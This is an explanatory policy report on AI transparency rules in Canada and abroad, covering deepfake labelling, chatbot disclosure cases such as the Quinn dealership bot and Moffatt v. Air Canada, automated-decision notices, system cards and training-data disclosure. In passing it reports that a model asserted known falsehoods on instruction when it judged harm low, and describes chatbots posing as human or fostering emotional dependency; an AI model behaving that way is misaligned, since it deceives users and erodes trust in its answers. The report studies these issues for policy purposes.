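| China | Generators, platforms and users who post | Text, images, sound, video and virtual scenes | A generator may omit the visible label at a user's request if it keeps records | Those in other laws |
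| South Korea | Businesses that provide AI products | Output of generative AI, with clear notice of realistic fakes | More flexible notice for artistic works | Up to 30 million won |

It is too early to know how well these laws work. In July, ISED found only limited evidence that they had made people better at identifying AI-generated content. There is more evidence that the laws have affected companies, since Anthropic and OpenAI introduced text marks largely because of the EU's rules. The rise in platform labelling by September 2026 is weaker evidence, because older AI systems did not yet have to comply.

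### One scam video under each law

A criminal outside Canada downloads an open video model, which anyone can run on their own computer. He disables its watermark and makes a video in which Carney recommends a cryptocurrency platform. He then buys a Facebook advertisement to show the video to people in Ontario.

If C-34 were in force and the regulations covered Facebook, its owner, Meta, would need adequate measures to label such videos. Advertisements appear to count, because the duty covers any synthetic content accessible on the service. If the file had no mark, Meta would have to rely on detection software, complaints or its own checks on advertisers. Even if Meta recognised the fake, it would only have to label the video, not take it down, because fraud is not on the bill's list of harmful content. If a viewer forwarded the video in a private message, the copy would not need a label.

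C-16 would not apply because the video is not sexual. C-25 might apply because it shows a party leader, and fraud is a crime whatever tools the criminal uses. In a document published by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, the Competition Bureau also noted that misleading deepfakes may violate the Competition Act and anti-spam law. But the authorities would have to find the man and then reach him in another country. In the Lloyds' case, the police said the chance of recovering the money was slim.

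In the EU, free and open-source systems are exempt from much of the AI Act but not from Article 50. A developer that offered this video generator there would have to build in a mark, but could not stop someone with his own copy from disabling it. The criminal would have to disclose the deepfake himself only if there was a link to the EU, such as viewers there, and he would presumably ignore that duty. South Korea's law would apply to a business that supplied the generator to Koreans, but not to the criminal.

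The model's developer might have too few users for California's law to apply. From January 2027, however, websites that host AI systems for download must not knowingly offer generators that don't add the required marks. This would make such generators harder to find, but the criminal could still use a foreign website or alter the software himself.

China's approach comes closest to dealing with unmarked videos. Platforms there must look for other traces of AI generation and label the content as suspected AI-generated if they find any. A similar rule in Canada could help catch some scams, but it could also lead platforms to label genuine videos as suspected AI-generated.

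Even an accurate label might not have protected the Lloyds, because they would have had to see it before they left their phone number on the website. Doug Lloyd's friends later told him the investment was a fraud, but he trusted the adviser and the official-looking websites. In experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues, labels warning that an image could mislead had only a modest effect. For scams in paid ads, a platform would probably protect more people by verifying the advertiser and removing the video than by adding a label.

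### Duties for developers, platforms and uploaders

Developers can probably mark most ordinary AI-generated content at the lowest cost. A few large companies run the most popular generators, and those that operate in Europe already have to mark their output. A mark in the file can also stay there when someone sends the file by email or private message, channels that C-34 does not cover. OpenMedia wants both visible and hidden marks. The government's 2023 amendments to AIDA would have made the first supplier of a general-purpose system responsible for marking its output. Canada's voluntary code still recommends that developers offer a free, reliable way to detect their systems' output.

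The main weakness of this approach is that it depends on cooperation. ISED acknowledges that detecting deliberate deception may require different methods from supporting honest disclosure. A duty on developers would help a newspaper check where a picture came from, but it would do much less to stop the man with the fake Carney video.

Platforms are better placed to deal with someone who posts a fake video, because they can combine weak evidence in the video with information about the account and who paid for the advertisement. However, a platform that risked a penalty only for missed fakes might label far too much, which is presumably why C-34 also counts false labels.

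A narrower duty would be easier to enforce. Parliament could require platforms to preserve any marks in the files they receive and to show a label when they find one. The regulator could test compliance by uploading marked files, much as Indicator and Rijsbosch et al. did. The duty would not cover unmarked scams, but it would address a failure that platforms can already fix. California will soon have a similar rule.

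Uploaders usually know the most about how they made their content. An advertising agency, for example, knows whether the family in its photograph is real. Platforms already ask users to disclose AI-generated content. A legal duty on uploaders would suit the Canadian Bar Association's proportionate approach, since uploaders can judge whether AI changed what the content represents. But criminals would lie, and a regulator could not check millions of honest people. The EU avoids part of this problem by excluding personal, non-professional use, so a teenager who posts a joke does not have the same duty as an advertising agency.

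These duties also depend on each other, because a platform can read a mark only if the developer added one, and the mark is of little use to viewers if the platform then removes it. C-34 covers only platforms, so in practice it would rely on marks that other countries require. That may work for many popular generators because their developers also serve Europe. But Canada could not control what those companies mark, and would have no remedy if they marked content only for their European customers.

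## When people should be told they are dealing with an AI system

A chatbot can affect people's choices while they are making them, and other AI systems help to judge people who never see the system. In the Government of Canada news release, Solomon said Canadians need to know "when they are interacting with AI systems". In its discussion paper, ISED describes three situations that could count as interaction, and each needs a different kind of notice.

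### Talking to AI, being judged by it, and seeing what it selects

A customer who texts a shop may not know whether a person or a machine is replying. She needs a short notice at the start, before she relies on an answer or reveals something private. AI can also take part in a conversation between two people, for instance by translating a phone call. Both speakers then need to know that an odd or rude sentence might be a translation error.

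If a company uses AI to screen job applications, applicants need to know this before they apply. A notice in a chat window would not reach them. Applicants the company rejects also need to know what counted against them and how to ask for a review. A notice in the job posting cannot give those reasons, because the company has not yet made its decision.

AI also selects much of what people see online. ISED notes that people disagree about whether this counts as interacting with AI. A notice on every recommended video would soon be useless, since nearly everything in the feed would have one. It would be more helpful to have a standing explanation of what the system takes into account and a way for users to change that. The EU's Digital Services Act takes this approach. It requires platforms to explain the main criteria behind their recommendations, and the largest platforms must also offer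 an option that doesn't rely on profiling the user.

ISED suggests that a meaningful notice might also have to explain the system's role, its use of personal information and any human oversight. The consultation paper only asks questions about who should be responsible for transparency and how high the bar for disclosure should be. Canadian HR Reporter's *Ottawa launches public consultations on AI transparency* overstates this by telling employers that the paper makes organisations that use AI responsible and sets a high bar.

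### What a notice would have changed for two customers

In May 2026, a Toronto man asked a BMW dealership online whether it would buy back his car, which needed major repairs. "Quinn" replied by text message and offered $27,162.79. When the man countered with $28,500, Quinn said the dealership would consider it and booked a meeting to complete the sale. A sales consultant then phoned to withdraw the offer, explaining that Quinn was an AI chatbot and had made a mistake, and that the dealership would pay $20,000 at most. According to ISED, nothing in the conversation had indicated that Quinn wasn't human.

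The dealership's chatbot offered to buy the car for exactly what the customer still owed on it, according to Canadian Auto Dealer's *It's okay to stub your toe* (2026). The sales manager blamed an employee's miscommunication, which led the chatbot to treat the loan balance as the purchase price, according to The Drive's *BMW Dealer Forced to Pay $5,000 Extra for Used X3*. The dealership honoured the offer after CBC News contacted it. AutoSpies reported that the dealership also planned to tell customers more clearly when they were dealing with AI.

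If Quinn's first message had included a notice that it was an AI, the customer might have asked a manager to confirm the price. He told CBC News that he felt embarrassed and angry about having negotiated with a bot, which a notice would have prevented. The notice would not have corrected the price, though, and an employee could have confused the same two figures. The customer mainly needed to know whether Quinn could commit the dealership to a purchase, and he could not have learned that from the statement "I am an AI assistant".

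A fuller notice might say that a manager has to approve any price. Customers would then know not to count on the money yet, but the dealership could also back out of an offer more easily. A law that required notices without specifying who must pay for a chatbot's mistakes could reduce customers' protection even as it kept them better informed.

The best-known Canadian ruling on a chatbot's mistake is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto after a grandmother's death. According to the chatbot, passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to the airline's policy page, which ruled out claims after travel. Air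 Canada refused the refund, and Moffatt took the airline to the tribunal.

The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees. It understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and it rejected that argument. It found Air Canada responsible for all information on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page.

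A notice that the chatbot was an AI system would probably have changed very little for Moffatt. The tribunal observed that both sides implicitly agreed the chatbot was not an employee. Moffatt needed the chatbot to give a correct answer, or the airline to honour the wrong one.

A broader warning, such as "AI can make mistakes, so please check our policies", might even have weakened the claim, which depended on whether it was reasonable to rely on the chatbot. The tribunal found this reliance reasonable and saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. It might have dismissed the warning too, but Air Canada would have had a better argument. Other courts don't have to follow the tribunal's decisions, so they could give more weight to a warning.

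*The Bot Gave Away the Store*, a commentary on customer service chatbots, applies the legal principle of apparent authority, under which a business may have to honour a promise made by someone it has let customers believe can act for it. The principle fits Quinn quite well, since the chatbot had a human name and could book the meeting to complete the sale. It is harder to apply when a customer has reason to doubt an offer. The commentary cites an anonymous online post about a shop whose AI assistant offered a customer 80% off, after which the customer placed an order worth more than £8,000. A customer who knows such an offer came from a bot has more reason to check it.

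### Deception, stakes or sector

ISED describes three views of when a notice should be compulsory. Some people would require one when a system could be mistaken for a human. Others would require one when AI plays a part in important exchanges or decisions, such as those about money, health or work. A third group prefers separate rules for each sector. The table applies these tests to four kinds of system.

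| System | Risk of deception | Stakes | Sector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop chatbot | Notice if customers could take it for an employee | Notice for an offer on a car, but not for opening hours | Notice only if retail or consumer rules require it |
| Companion chatbot | Notice if users could believe a person is replying | Notice if users rely on it for advice or emotional support | Depends on whether the law treats it as health care, entertainment or a category of its own |
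| Hiring screen | No notice, because applicants do not talk to it | Notice | Notice if employment law requires it |
| Spam filter | No notice | Usually no notice | Usually no notice |

The deception test would have covered Quinn, and it is fairly easy to apply because a company can judge before launch whether customers are likely to be misled. But it would not cover the hiring screen, which may matter far more to the applicant.

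The stakes test covers the hiring screen, but it is harder to apply to conversations because the stakes can change partway through. A customer might ask when a dealership opens and then ask what it would pay for her car. If the notice appeared only with the price, she might already have assumed she was talking to a salesperson. The dealership could avoid this by giving the notice at the start whenever its chatbot can discuss a sale.

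Sector-specific rules can be more precise, and the regulators who write them know the field. They work less well for a general-purpose chatbot, which one person might ask about a prescription, a mortgage and a dismissal on the same day.

People who download a companion app usually know that the companion is AI, so a notice at the start adds little. The greater danger is that a lonely or young user becomes dependent on the companion anyway. A law that aims to prevent this has to address how the chatbot behaves, as well as whether it discloses that it is AI.

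Spam filters are a useful test of whether a disclosure rule is too broad. A filter screens thousands of messages and occasionally hides an important one, such as a job offer. But a notice about every blocked message would be as annoying as the spam, so a folder where users can look for missing messages is a better solution. ISED similarly suggests that a notice may be unnecessary when AI works in the background and has minimal effects on people.

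Parliament could use the deception test for conversations and the stakes test for decisions. The two federal bills roughly follow this division.

### Bill C-34's rules for chatbots

Under the text of Bill C-34 published by the Parliament of Canada, operators of regulated chatbot services would need adequate measures to reduce the risk of certain harmful behaviour, including:

- posing as a human in a way that is likely to mislead the user, or otherwise deceiving users about being AI
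- posing as a doctor, lawyer or other licensed professional, and giving advice on that basis that a user could reasonably be expected to rely on
- using manipulative techniques to create or maintain an emotional attachment, in a way that may lead the user to withdraw from other people or lose touch with reality.

These clauses do not explicitly require a notice. An operator could show one, train the chatbot to answer truthfully when someone asks whether it is human, or both. The clauses are stricter in one respect than a duty to show a notice, because they apply to the whole conversation. A line of small print would hardly be enough if the chatbot later claimed to be a person. It is less clear whether a chatbot with a human name is "posing" if it never claims to be human and nobody asks.

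The other two clauses are also narrower than they appear. A chatbot could answer a legal question without breaking the second clause, provided it did not pose as a lawyer. The third would prohibit encouraging users to become attached to a chatbot only if the attachment might isolate them or disconnect them from reality. ISED's summary, which refers to "actively encouraging emotional dependency", leaves out this condition.

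The bill covers only chatbots that people can use, over several exchanges or sessions, to simulate a lasting human-like relationship, such as a friendship, a romance or therapy. Companion apps clearly qualify. ChatGPT probably does too, because some people use it that way even though it has many other purposes. As with social media services, smaller chatbots would be exempt unless the government added them.

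C-34 is less likely to cover a dealership's chatbot. If the chatbot runs on a general-purpose model, it might be able to act as a friend, but the regulations could exclude systems that serve only a specified purpose, such as customer service. The bill also covers only chatbots available on a website or through an app, and Quinn wrote by text message. C-34 would therefore probably not have helped Quinn, whose experience ISED chose as its case study on AI interaction.

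Companies covered by the bill would have to explain their safety measures in public guidelines and give users an easy way to report a chatbot that had posed as a human. They would also have to assess how well their measures worked and send the assessment to the Digital Safety Commission. These assessments could give Canada better evidence about notices than it has now.

Canada's voluntary code already covers some of the chatbots that C-34 would not. Companies that sign it promise to clearly and prominently identify any AI system that people could mistake for a human. But a business that hasn't signed can call its chatbot a "virtual assistant" without mentioning AI, and ISED found that some businesses use vague terms like this.

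### Notices about automated decisions

Bill C-36 covers the use of personal information in automated decision systems. Blakes' *Third Time's the Charm* explains that the bill defines these systems as any technology that assists or replaces human judgement. Both a neural network and a spreadsheet that scores loan applications by fixed rules could count. A company could not avoid the rules by having an employee approve the software's recommendations.

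The duties would apply only to predictions, recommendations or decisions with serious effects on people. According to The Legal 500's *Canada tables Bill C-36*, the earlier privacy bill, C-27, covered systems that could have a "significant impact", while C-36 requires a legal or similarly significant effect. Refusing someone a mortgage would almost certainly qualify, and recommending a film would not. Charging someone a somewhat higher insurance premium could be harder to classify.

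A company that used such a system would have to publish a general account of its use. Anyone affected could ask for an explanation. Gowling WLG reports that the explanation would cover the type of personal information involved, where it came from and the main factors behind the result.

The weakness of this arrangement is that people have to ask. A rejected borrower who assumes a bank employee assessed her application has little reason to search the bank's website for its account of automated decisions. Unless the bank tells her software was involved, she may never use her right to an explanation.

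CCLA's *Proposed Bill C-36, Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* counts the transparency rule among the bill's few improvements to existing law, but argues that broad exceptions for business activities weaken it.

Since September 2023, Quebec's private-sector privacy law has required a company to tell a person when it makes a decision about them using only automated processing of personal information. The company must give this notice no later than the decision. If the person asks, it must explain which personal information it used and the main reasons for the decision. It must also give the person a chance to present their case to an employee who can review the decision.

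Quebec's rule has a different gap because it covers only fully automated decisions. If software recommends rejecting a borrower and an employee makes the final decision, the company may not have to tell the borrower about the software. An employee who approves hundreds of recommendations a day without reading the files may have very little influence on the result, but a borrower would find that hard to prove.

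Since January 2026, Ontario employers with at least 25 employees that use AI to screen, assess or select applicants have had to say so in their public job postings, even when a manager makes the final choice. Employers do not have to disclose the criteria the software uses, and the rule does not give rejected applicants a right to an explanation.

Suppose a retailer receives 400 applications, uses AI to rank them and has a manager interview the top 20. In Ontario, the job posting must mention the AI. In Quebec, nobody read the application of the person ranked 350th, so she could argue that the software alone rejected her. The retailer could reply that a manager chose whom to hire. C-36 might not apply to her. Current federal privacy law covers job applicants only in federally regulated industries, such as banking and airlines, and the new law could have the same limit.

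The Ontario applicant learns about the AI early enough to decide whether to apply, and the Quebec applicant may get reasons and a review. A combined rule could require a line in the job posting and another in the rejection letter, with instructions for requesting an explanation. The employer would have to write only two short notices, which would be enough for most applicants.

### Chatbot notices in Europe and the United States

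Global News' *Europe’s new AI transparency rules are in effect* (2026) asked whether Canada should copy the EU's rules, which require AI systems to tell users explicitly that they are dealing with AI. This duty, in Article 50(1) of the AI Act, applies to every sector, except when the use of AI is obvious from the circumstances. Several US states have passed narrower laws, often for a particular kind of chatbot.

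| Jurisdiction | Who has the duty | When people must get a notice |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50(1) | Providers of AI systems that interact directly with people | By the first interaction, unless the use of AI is obvious |
| California | Operators of companion chatbots | If a reasonable person could believe the chatbot was human; known minors also get reminders at least every three hours |
| New York | Operators of AI companions | At the start, and at least every three hours in a long conversation |
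| Utah | Businesses that use generative AI with consumers; suppliers of mental health chatbots | When a consumer clearly asks; earlier for mental health chatbots and for high-risk services in licensed professions |
| Colorado | Developers and deployers of AI systems that interact with consumers | When a consumer interacts with the system |
| Maine | Businesses that use chatbots in trade with consumers | If a reasonable consumer could believe the chatbot was human |

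ISED listed these state laws in July 2026, and they can change quickly. Colorado's legislature, for example, postponed its AI law before it took effect. ISED also cautioned that it was too early to judge the practical impact of most of these duties.

Quinn would probably have needed a notice in both the EU and Maine. The EU requires the supplier to design the chatbot so that it tells people they are dealing with an AI system, whereas Maine requires the business using the chatbot to tell them. Making the supplier responsible is efficient, because one company can build the notice into software that hundreds of dealerships buy. But the dealership may be able to change the chatbot's name and opening message, so the law should also forbid it from removing the notice.

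Utah's general rule would have helped only if the customer had asked whether Quinn was human. The rule keeps notices out of routine conversations, but the people who most need a notice don't ask because they don't suspect they are talking to an AI. New York's and California's laws on companion chatbots would not have covered a chatbot that only buys and sells cars.

New York's repeated reminders are meant for people who become absorbed in a long conversation. They may help a child who has begun to think of a chatbot as a person, but an adult who knows her companion is AI, and is attached to it anyway, will learn nothing from a reminder three hours later.

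For automated decisions, the EU relies on rules other than Article 50(1) of the AI Act. The Act will require many organisations that use high-risk systems, including hiring software, to inform the people concerned, but the EU has postponed that duty to December 2027. Article 50(1) alone does not require anyone to tell a European job applicant that software ranked her.

### What notices do to trust, sales and reliance

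A company can have a strong financial reason not to tell customers they are dealing with AI. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company to receive sales calls from chatbots or human workers. Chatbots that did not identify themselves sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When customers were told at the start that the caller was a chatbot, purchases were almost 80% lower.

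Customers who knew they were dealing with a chatbot were curt and considered it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. The effect was weaker if the notice came later or if customers had experience with AI. A business could therefore protect its sales by delaying the notice until a customer had nearly decided, when it would help the customer least. This is a good argument for requiring the notice at the start.

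The experiment does not show whether customers were better off with a notice. Some may have avoided a product they did not need, and others may have missed a good one. The experiment also took place before ChatGPT was released, so the effect could be smaller now that more people have used a capable chatbot.

Notices can also make people discount sound advice. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) reports two studies in which 2,280 people saw examples of medical advice. The advice was the same whether it was attributed to a doctor, to AI or to a doctor using AI. People considered it less reliable and less empathetic, and were less willing to follow it, when they believed AI was involved, even alongside a doctor.

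Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) found a similar effect on cooperation in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*. About 700 people repeatedly played a game in which both players do better if they cooperate but each is tempted to cheat. Bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate when players believed the bots were human, but this advantage disappeared when players knew they were playing a bot.

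These results count against the idea that a notice will automatically increase trust in the system that carries it. They don't rule out a wider benefit, which none of the three experiments tested. If every chatbot had to identify itself, people could be more confident that an unlabelled correspondent was human.

They also measured how much people trusted or cooperated with AI, without testing whether people did so at the right times. More doubt would have helped Quinn's customer, because the offer was wrong, but it would not help a patient who receives correct advice. A better experiment would use a customer service chatbot that is sometimes wrong, show a notice to half its users, and count how often each group caught errors and rejected correct answers. If the notice only made people reject more of both correct and incorrect answers, information about what the chatbot does badly might be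 more useful.

Some people would want a notice even if it didn't improve their decisions. They may object to being deceived about whether they are talking to a person. That objection is a reasonable ground for a law, but it justifies only a short notice saying that they are talking to an AI system. Longer notices need evidence that they help.

### How many notices people will read

Like OpenMedia, ISED warns of "disclosure fatigue", but it gives no figures. The evidence from other kinds of notice is mixed.

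In *The biggest lie on the Internet* (2020), Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 people to sign up for a fictitious social network, and 74% skipped its privacy policy. The others spent an average of 73 seconds on a text that would have taken about half an hour to read. Of all participants, 98% missed clauses in the terms of service that allowed the network to share data with employers and the US National Security Agency, and to take a user's first-born child as payment.

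Short warnings can work much better. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million browser security warnings. Firefox users ignored about a tenth of the warnings about malicious or fraudulent sites, and Chrome users ignored about a quarter. But Chrome users ignored 70% of the warnings about a site's security certificate, compared with a third for Firefox users. A warning's design and how often people see it unnecessarily probably both affect whether they heed it.

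A one-line AI notice is much more like a browser warning than a privacy policy, so the worst findings about people not reading privacy policies don't apply to it directly. But browser warnings interrupt people and ask them to make a choice, while a line above a chat window is easy to miss. The notice may also have no human reader if a customer sends an AI agent to negotiate for her.

Read strictly, OpenMedia's proposal to limit notices to consequential moments would let a shop chatbot answer a question about opening hours without identifying itself as AI. It would also put a notice next to Quinn's offer, where the customer could have asked for a manager.

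The Canadian Bar Association wants extra protection for minors, according to CBA National. Such protection could justify repeated reminders that a companion chatbot popular with teenagers is an AI, but the same reminders would only irritate a customer asking about a refund.

The danger of fatigue is a stronger argument against long or repeated notices than against a single line at the start of a conversation. A business can add that line for almost nothing, although it may lose some sales. More detailed information could wait until the person has a decision to make. In Quinn's case, the dealership could have used one sentence in the first text message to tell the customer that Quinn was AI, and another with the $27,162.79 offer to say whether it would honour that offer.

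## What developers should publish about their systems and training data

People who know that a chatbot is AI still need information about the system itself to judge how well it does a particular job. ISED treats this information as a separate area of the consultation. The information covers what a system can and cannot do and how its developer built it, including the training data.

The information people need about an AI system depends on how it affects them. A tenant who asks a chatbot about a rent increase needs to know whether it looks up the law or writes a likely answer from patterns it learned in training. She also needs to know when its training data ends, because the rules may have changed since then. A list of the websites in that data wouldn't help her, but a novelist who suspects that a company copied her books would want one, and may not care how well the chatbot answers questions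 about rent.

| Reader | What the system can do | How the developer built it |
|---|---|---|
| Member of the public | Suitable uses, common errors, whether it checks sources, when its knowledge ends | Whether the company trains on users' conversations |
| Business buyer | Test results on similar tasks, known failures, security weaknesses | Whether the data suit the buyer's customers and came with the necessary licences |
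| Researcher | Test methods and results in enough detail to repeat the tests | What the data contain, with samples or direct access |
| Rights holder | Whether the system reproduces protected works | Whether a particular work is in the data and how the company obtained it |

The deployer has to supply some of these facts. ISED points out that two tools with similar underlying models can differ greatly in reliability, for instance because only one draws on a curated database.

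### Fake cases in Canadian courts

ISED's case study is about people who trusted AI with legal research. A review of decisions on CanLII, a free online database of Canadian law, found 132 from January 2024 to March 2026 in which at least one party had cited a case that does not exist. The decisions came from 44 courts and tribunals, and in 96 of them the court or tribunal found or inferred that AI had invented the case.

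The true number is probably higher. Courtready, a legal technology company, did a similar search using phrases that judges write when they cannot verify a case. That search would have missed decisions with different wording, decisions that never reached CanLII, and fake cases that judges did not notice.

The National Magazine opinion article *The missing defendant in Canada's fictitious case law crisis* (2026) counted seven decisions involving fictitious case law in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 51 by mid-April 2026. More people now use chatbots and judges have learned to look for fake cases, so the increase does not show that AI has become less accurate.

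Better documentation might have helped some of these people, but only if they had seen it at the right moment. In 113 of the 138 decisions in that count, the person who cited the fake cases had no lawyer. Many chatbots already display a warning such as "AI can make mistakes", which National Magazine compares to fine print. The warning applies to every answer, so it does not help people decide which to check.

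A more useful warning would appear next to the citations. It would say that the chatbot has not confirmed that these cases exist and that the user should look up each one on CanLII, which would take a few minutes. A tenant preparing for a hearing would probably not have seen a technical document on the developer's website.

Even with the better warning, people would miss some errors. Slaw, an online legal magazine, reported 28 Canadian decisions about other kinds of AI misuse, including a fake quotation from a real case. Someone who looked up that case would have found it and might have stopped there, without checking the quotation.

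Lawyers have made the same mistakes with specialised products. According to Bennett Jones' *Update Requirements and Guidelines From Canadian Regulators*, a lawyer in a Federal Court case used Visto.ai, a research tool for immigration practitioners, and it invented two cases. A published error rate would have been useful, because people have more reason to trust a tool designed for legal research. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article which found that legal research tools hallucinated, or made things up, at rates of 17% to 33%, even though they retrieve documents before answering. Newer versions may do better, so published error rates should include the date of the test.

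Lawyers already have a duty to check their sources, and courts can punish those who don't. In *Inconsistent consequences*, Macintosh Zheng (2026) reviewed 177 decisions on AI misuse up to June 2026. Courts and tribunals imposed a serious sanction in 35, gave a warning in 82 and did nothing in 60. One costs order required a lawyer to pay $17,550 personally, while another was for $100.

Changing the chatbot would probably prevent more fake citations than publishing any document. It could search a legal database for every case it cites and leave out those it cannot find. National Magazine reports that most public chatbots have no access to such databases, sometimes because the databases block them. Until they have access, a specific warning is an easy partial remedy.

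### What a system card tells readers

Much of what developers disclose appears in model cards and system cards. A model card describes a model's capabilities, limitations and suitable uses, while a system card describes how the finished system behaves, including its safeguards.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, is more than 200 pages long. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards, and only vetted users have direct access to Mythos. The card reports tests in seven areas, including tests of whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, how well it resists prompt injection, how honest it is, and how well it does legal and office work.

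Some of the results are unflattering. When instructed to assert something it knew to be false, the model complied more often than other recent Claude models if it judged the harm to be low. When answering factual questions from memory, it declined less often than the earlier Mythos 5 and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. Someone who wants a list of court cases should know this, but is unlikely to look for it in a document of that length.

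The card's description of the training data is less than a page long. Anthropic says it used publicly available information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. It says its web crawler, ClaudeBot, follows website owners' instructions and does not enter password-protected pages. The description does not include the datasets' names or sizes, so an author could not tell whether her book was in the data, and a researcher could not work out how much of the text was in French.

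According to deeplearning.ai's *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic likewise did not disclose the size, architecture, training data or training methods of the models it released in June.

Anthropic ran most of the tests itself, though outside evaluators also took part. ISED notes that much of the information companies publish about AI systems is self-reported, with limited outside verification.

Cards for models that anyone can download vary more. *Learning From the Best* (2026) examined the cards of 18 popular models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Twelve had sections on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) cites research showing that documentation tends to cover training data and intended use better than limitations and testing, almost the reverse of Anthropic's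 card. Limitations and testing are what a business most needs to know about before it builds on a model.

Developers can document their models well. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scored 39 models on 21 questions based on the documentation requirements of the EU's AI Act. The models averaged 64% of the available points, but Apertus 70B, a Swiss model designed with the Act in mind, scored 90%.

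### How much companies disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) is the most detailed comparison of companies. A foundation model is a large model that companies can adapt for many different products. This edition of the index, published in December 2025, is the third and latest.

The index has 100 indicators, each a piece of information that a company could publish. Thirty-four cover the data, computing power and other resources used to build the model, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover its distribution, use and effects. The researchers asked companies to report on their own practices. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) shows that seven did, and that the researchers prepared reports on six others, including Anthropic and xAI.

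The 13 companies scored an average of about 41 out of 100. IBM came first with 95, and xAI and Midjourney came last with 14. A middle group of Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and how people used their models and what effects this had.

The average was 58 in 2024, but the drop exaggerates any change in behaviour because the researchers rewrote many of the indicators and scored a different group of companies. Some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, published its computing power, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

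A high score does not mean that a model is safe or accurate. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the questions in its own tests. Without that information, a business buyer cannot tell whether a model solved a problem or reproduced an answer from its training data.

ISED suggests that companies already have commercial reasons to publish information, partly because business customers ask for it. The index gives this some support, since its three highest scorers all focus on business customers and companies that sell to consumers disclosed less. Commercial pressure may therefore lead companies to publish fairly good documents for a bank choosing a supplier, but much poorer ones for the bank's customers.

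### Who uses the documents

*Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build AI products and 56 people who work on AI policy. Only 29% of the users knew of system cards or had used them, compared with 73% of the builders and 68% of the policymakers. Users who knew about system cards rated their usefulness at 69 out of 100, while builders rated it at 80.

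The researchers recruited people in several countries, mostly through an online platform, so the figures may not hold for Canadians. They asked people whether documents were useful but did not test whether anyone understood them.

The survey also asked which features would be most useful in particular situations. For a low-stakes question, 72% of users put the sources behind an answer among their top three. For a health question, 44% chose information about what the system should not be used for, compared with 12% for the low-stakes question. Signs of how certain the system was had the largest gap between importance to users and perceived availability.

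These users seem to want help with the answer in front of them, which a separate document can't give. But a certainty score would need careful testing, because a 95% score on an invented court case would be more dangerous than no score.

Documents can also be easier to use if they have more than one level of detail. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a format that presents the same test records in two ways. The default is a plain-language summary, which might say that the company did not document how it prompted the model during a test. Researchers can switch to a version with the methods and settings. People interviewed about the format generally liked it, but that is not evidence that it would improve their decisions.

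### What creators want to know about training data

Creators such as SOCAN's members want to know whether a company trained its systems on their work, while developers object that a full list of training data would be impractical and would expose trade secrets. Developers may also worry that an accurate list would get them sued.

Developers could let creators check whether their work was in the training data without publishing the full list of works used. A songwriter, for example, could enter a song into a lookup tool. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, call this "membership access" and consider it the minimum that creators need to protect their copyright. They know of no policy that requires it.

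Such a tool would be hard to build well. The training data might include reviews that quote a novel at length but not the novel itself. A search for identical wording would miss a translation or a copy with spelling mistakes. Outsiders could not check the tool's answers just by questioning the model, because a model may be unable to reproduce a text it was trained on and can sometimes produce a passage that was not in its training data.

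A lookup tool would expose fewer trade secrets than a full list. A competitor could still enter thousands of titles to find out what was in the data, so a company would need to limit the number of searches.

Existing laws require much less. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content, using a template from the European AI Office. The European Commission issued guidelines for the summary in July 2025, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine companies that ignore them. A common template makes companies easier to compare, but a novelist usually cannot learn from a summary whether a particular book is in the data.

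California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data online. The summary must cover the sources and size of the datasets, whether they include copyrighted or personal information, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and whether it used synthetic data. The law does not prescribe a format. A novelist who reads that the data include copyrighted works may learn little, because she probably suspected it already.

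In December 2025, xAI sued California over AB 2013, arguing that the law would force it to reveal trade secrets. That argument would be stronger if the law required a full list of works rather than broad categories.

Creators have little reason to sue under AB 2013 themselves. Shen and colleagues explain that creators would have to show that the failure to disclose had cost them money, and that they could not collect civil penalties. They could gain more from a copyright claim. A developer may also decide it is safer to break the disclosure law than to publish evidence for a copyright case.

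### The privacy findings on OpenAI

Training data can also contain personal information. In 2026, the federal privacy commissioner and several provincial authorities concluded that OpenAI had violated Canadian privacy law when it trained ChatGPT. Castro (2026) criticised the decision in *Canada’s Privacy Ruling on AI Training Data Sets a Bad Precedent*, written for the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF).

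According to Castro, the federal commissioner accepted that developing generative AI was an appropriate purpose, but found that OpenAI had made "overbroad" use of publicly accessible information and that people would not reasonably have expected a company to train AI on what they had posted. OpenAI therefore lacked the consent it needed. It has since taken steps such as filtering personal information out of its training data, but British Columbia and Alberta found that these did not resolve the consent problem.

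Castro objects that no company could get express consent from billions of people, and that requiring it would effectively prohibit developing frontier AI in Canada. Search engines already make the same information easy to find, so Castro thinks regulators should ask whether training an AI system on it causes any additional harm.

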